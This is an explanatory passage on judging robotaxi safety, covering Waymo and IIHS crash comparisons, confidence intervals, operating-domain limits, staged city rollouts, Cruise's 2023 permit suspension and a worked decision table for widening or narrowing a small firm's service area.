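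Counting less serious crashes gives an answer much sooner because they are more common. In the table, the first three rates for human drivers are Waymo's estimates for the streets where it drives, and the last is the national death rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
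| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 273 million |

In an earlier update, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes in Atlanta over 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant result. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would still have had a 30% chance of avoiding them all, so a record with no such crashes would have been very weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

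Minor crashes are also an imperfect guide to deadly ones. A car that rarely scrapes a bumper may have a fault that appears only at high speed, such as a tendency to drive into a lane where people are working. The company's cars could drive millions of miles without an injury, and it could still have good reason to restrict them.

### What the robotaxi studies found

Waymo made the largest comparison, between its own crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026 and police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 96% fewer between vehicles at junctions.

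The serious-injury result is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. If the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99% for serious-injury crashes and 79% to 85% for all injury crashes. These intervals account for chance but not for errors in estimating the human rate.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the main independent comparison. It was written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It compares crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with crashes over 222 billion human miles in the same four urban areas. Companies have to report bumps that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers read each report, judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and kept 64 driverless Waymo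 crashes. The table gives Waymo's crash rate as a fraction of the human rate, so 1 means no difference.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Fraction of human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Waymo rear-ended another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side-on or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
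| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Caused a known non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |

The overall reduction is far too large to be due to chance, but the study doesn't show whether cyclists are safer. Waymo's later figures, which cover more than five times as many miles, indicate that they are.

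The choice of human benchmark can affect the result more than chance does. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most and adjusts for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and make no such adjustment. Waymo's own rate, 0.67, is 90% below the higher figure but only 47% below the lower one. The 47% is probably too low, because quiet suburbs lower the human rate and because Waymo counts minor alleged injuries that the police might never hear about. But anyone quoting the 90% should know how much it depends on Waymo's adjustments.

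Empty cars also complicate the injury comparison, since nobody inside them can be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in injury rate per crash between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good reply, and empty seats also can't explain why the cars crash less often.

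Jang, an independent researcher, compared the types of crashes instead of the crash rate so he could include companies that don't publish their mileage. He used a language model to sort 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 by type. Compared with human crashes, a much smaller share of the driverless ones involved a single vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path, though the result for turns depends partly on the model's sorting. Jang also found reason for caution about the crash reports, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the model's classification of the companies' accounts agreed in only seven.

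Some critics accept the figures but object to comparing the cars with human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called human driving a "way too low" bar. Human averages include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so a car can beat the average and still drive worse than a sober person paying attention. The average is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent today. It is less suitable for judging whether a company has fixed the faults it reasonably could, because regulators should expect those fixes however well or badly people drive.

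### Snow, motorways and new cities

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that per-mile comparisons are valid only if they account for place, conditions and operating domain. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its five areas get little snow. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other companies or to places that Waymo enters later.

Waymo argues that its results in Atlanta show that its cars are also safe in a city with different roads and traffic. This is partly convincing, since a car that recognises pedestrians in Phoenix will probably recognise them in Atlanta. But the reduction in injury crashes varies from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and driving in these cities doesn't test the car on packed snow, which can hide lane markings and lengthen braking distances.

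Waymo's good record on city streets may not carry over to freeways. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, and a car at 65 mph carries almost seven times as much energy as it does at 25. In 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Freeway crashes are more often severe than city crashes but rarer per mile, so the company also needs more miles there to measure a difference.

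A safety case for a new place can reuse some evidence, but the company should list what changes and test those things separately. Moving from Phoenix to Denver changes the road surface, the visibility of lane markings and the chance that ice covers a sensor. Driving ten million more miles in Phoenix would provide almost no evidence about any of these.

### Gates for going forward and triggers for going back

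Waymo usually enters a city in stages. First its cars drive themselves with a specialist on board. Then they drive without one, carrying only employees. Next they carry invited members of the public, and finally anyone with the app. In Dallas, Waymo started with invited riders in February 2026 and opened to everyone on 4 August, after carrying nearly 150,000 people. It planned driverless tests on Dallas freeways as the last step before taking passengers on them.

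If each of those riders took three five-mile trips, they covered about 2.25 million miles. That is enough to give some evidence about the rate of injury crashes, but far too little to judge the rate of serious ones. The stages are more useful for finding unexpected local problems, such as a junction that the cars misread, while few people are exposed to them.

Before each software release, Waymo compares test results with its published criteria and collects the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough. The company decides for itself whether it has met the criteria. The pace of expansion is also a concern. In July 2026 Waymo was about to start driverless trips for employees in Denver, and by September it was serving the public there. No snow falls on Denver's streets in those months, so any evidence about driving in snow had to come from earlier supervised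 drives or from elsewhere.

California also requires companies to get state approval at each stage. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. To test without a driver, a company must have a working communication link to the car and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the car. For deployment, it must also certify that the car operates only within the limits of its domain. The utilities commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

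Cruise completed these stages in August 2023, when the commission approved its paid service. Days later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the department asked the company to halve its fleet. On 24 October, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the department suspended the company's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not properly disclosing the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operation across the country that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

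The department was right to treat the disclosure failure as seriously as the crash. A regulator can tighten the limits to address a known fault, but if it can't trust the company's reports, it doesn't know what the fault is. Crash rates gave less guidance. Teoh and colleagues counted 38 police-reportable driverless crashes by Cruise in 2023, against 16 by Waymo, but couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise didn't publish comparable mileage. In San Francisco, where some mileage was available, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

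Waymo pulled back less far after the flooded-road incident of April 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the company's safety board reviewed the incident and decided on a recall four days after the company narrowed its domain. Waymo had also suspended service in San Antonio, and Transport Topics (2026) reported that its cars resumed driving there before they took passengers. This is a sensible way to return because it repeats an earlier gate before restoring full service.

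Narrowing the limits should require much weaker evidence than widening them. If one car drives into deep water, that is enough reason to close flood-prone roads to the fleet, even if its crash rate is excellent, because closing them for a week does little harm and leaving them open could drown someone. Widening the limits should require a good record over many miles, plus tests of whatever is new. Companies should write down both standards in advance, because after an incident they will be tempted to argue that it doesn't count.

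### How an old envelope becomes wrong

A limit that was right last year can become wrong without anyone changing it, because the software or the streets have changed. Waymo's August 2025 software release, for example, disrupted how its cars dealt with school buses. A new school, a diverted bus route or six months of roadworks can make an easy street difficult while the map still lists it as approved.

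A rare fault occurs more often as a fleet drives more miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Their total reached 170.7 million by the end of 2025, according to figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and they drove more than 90 million more in the first half of 2026. A fault that occurs once in 10 million miles would have occurred about five times from 2021 to 2024, but about every three weeks in the first half of 2026. A regulator who accepted the fault when the fleet was small might reasonably object to it now.

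A long safety record can obscure a recent rise in crashes. Waymo pools most of its driverless miles, across many versions of its software, because smaller samples give less certain results. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and an update then doubles the rate. After another 20 million miles, the pooled rate has risen only from 0.6 to 0.65. But those 20 million miles alone include 24 crashes, compared with the 12 expected at the old rate. If the rate hadn't changed, 24 or more crashes would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. A company should therefore track the total, but also track recent miles and each new version of the software or vehicle separately. Waymo does something similar when it puts a specialist back on board to test its system in a new model of car.

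The comparison with human drivers can also change when a robotaxi's driving doesn't. America's road death rate fell from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025, so a robotaxi that is no safer than before loses some of its advantage. The federal reporting rules also changed in June 2025 to leave out many minor incidents, which lowers the number of reported crashes even if the driving is no safer. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies don't have to report their mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether most fleets are getting better or worse. Requiring them to report monthly mileage for each city would cost little and fix much of this.

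### One firm's decision

Suppose the small-town robotaxi firm has run its ten cars for a year and wants to add the ring road, which has a 70 km/h limit. Each car drives 200 km a day, so the fleet has covered about 450,000 miles, without an injury. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would average 1.7 injury crashes over that distance, with an 18% chance of having none. The firm can't justify adding the ring road with its own crash record, and a town this size will never produce enough miles to do so. It has to rely on the maker's record with the same software on similar roads, and on tests of the new hazards.

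At 70 km/h a car needs 57 metres to stop on a wet road. The firm doubles this distance, as it did for the slower streets, and requires the car to detect a pedestrian at about 115 metres. The firm also stages lane closures with cones on a closed road. If the car missed none in 60 tests, the firm could be 95% confident only that the car misses fewer than 5% of closures. It therefore runs 300 tests, because no misses in 300 would lower that figure to 1%.

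Someone whose pay doesn't depend on expansion should make the decision, and should consider withdrawing and narrowing before widening. A firm that starts by considering a new road may overlook trouble on the roads its vehicles already use. One review can result in different decisions for different parts of the envelope.

| Decision | What justifies it | What the firm found | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
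| Withdraw | A dangerous fault that the firm can't tie to a place or condition, or records it can't trust | No such fault; an outside check of the crash records found nothing missing | Keeps the service running, and lets the duty manager stop the whole fleet without asking anyone |
| Narrow | A failure, or a worsening warning sign, that the firm can tie to a place or condition | Hard braking on Station Road rose from 4 to 11 times per 1,000 trips after a school opened there | Closes Station Road to its cars at the start and end of the school day, and investigates |
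| Keep | No sign of trouble inside the limit, but too little evidence beyond it | After dark, the cars missed 3 of 60 staged closures on the test road | Keeps the ring road off the map at night until the maker has changed the software and the firm has repeated the tests |
| Widen | A good record on similar roads, a passed test for every new hazard, and a way to reverse the change the same day | In dry daylight, the cars detected a dummy in a dark coat at 125 metres and missed none of 300 closures; the maker's record on similar roads is better than that of human drivers | Opens the ring road in dry daylight, with a safety driver for three months and then with employees only; closes it again the first time a car enters a closed lane |
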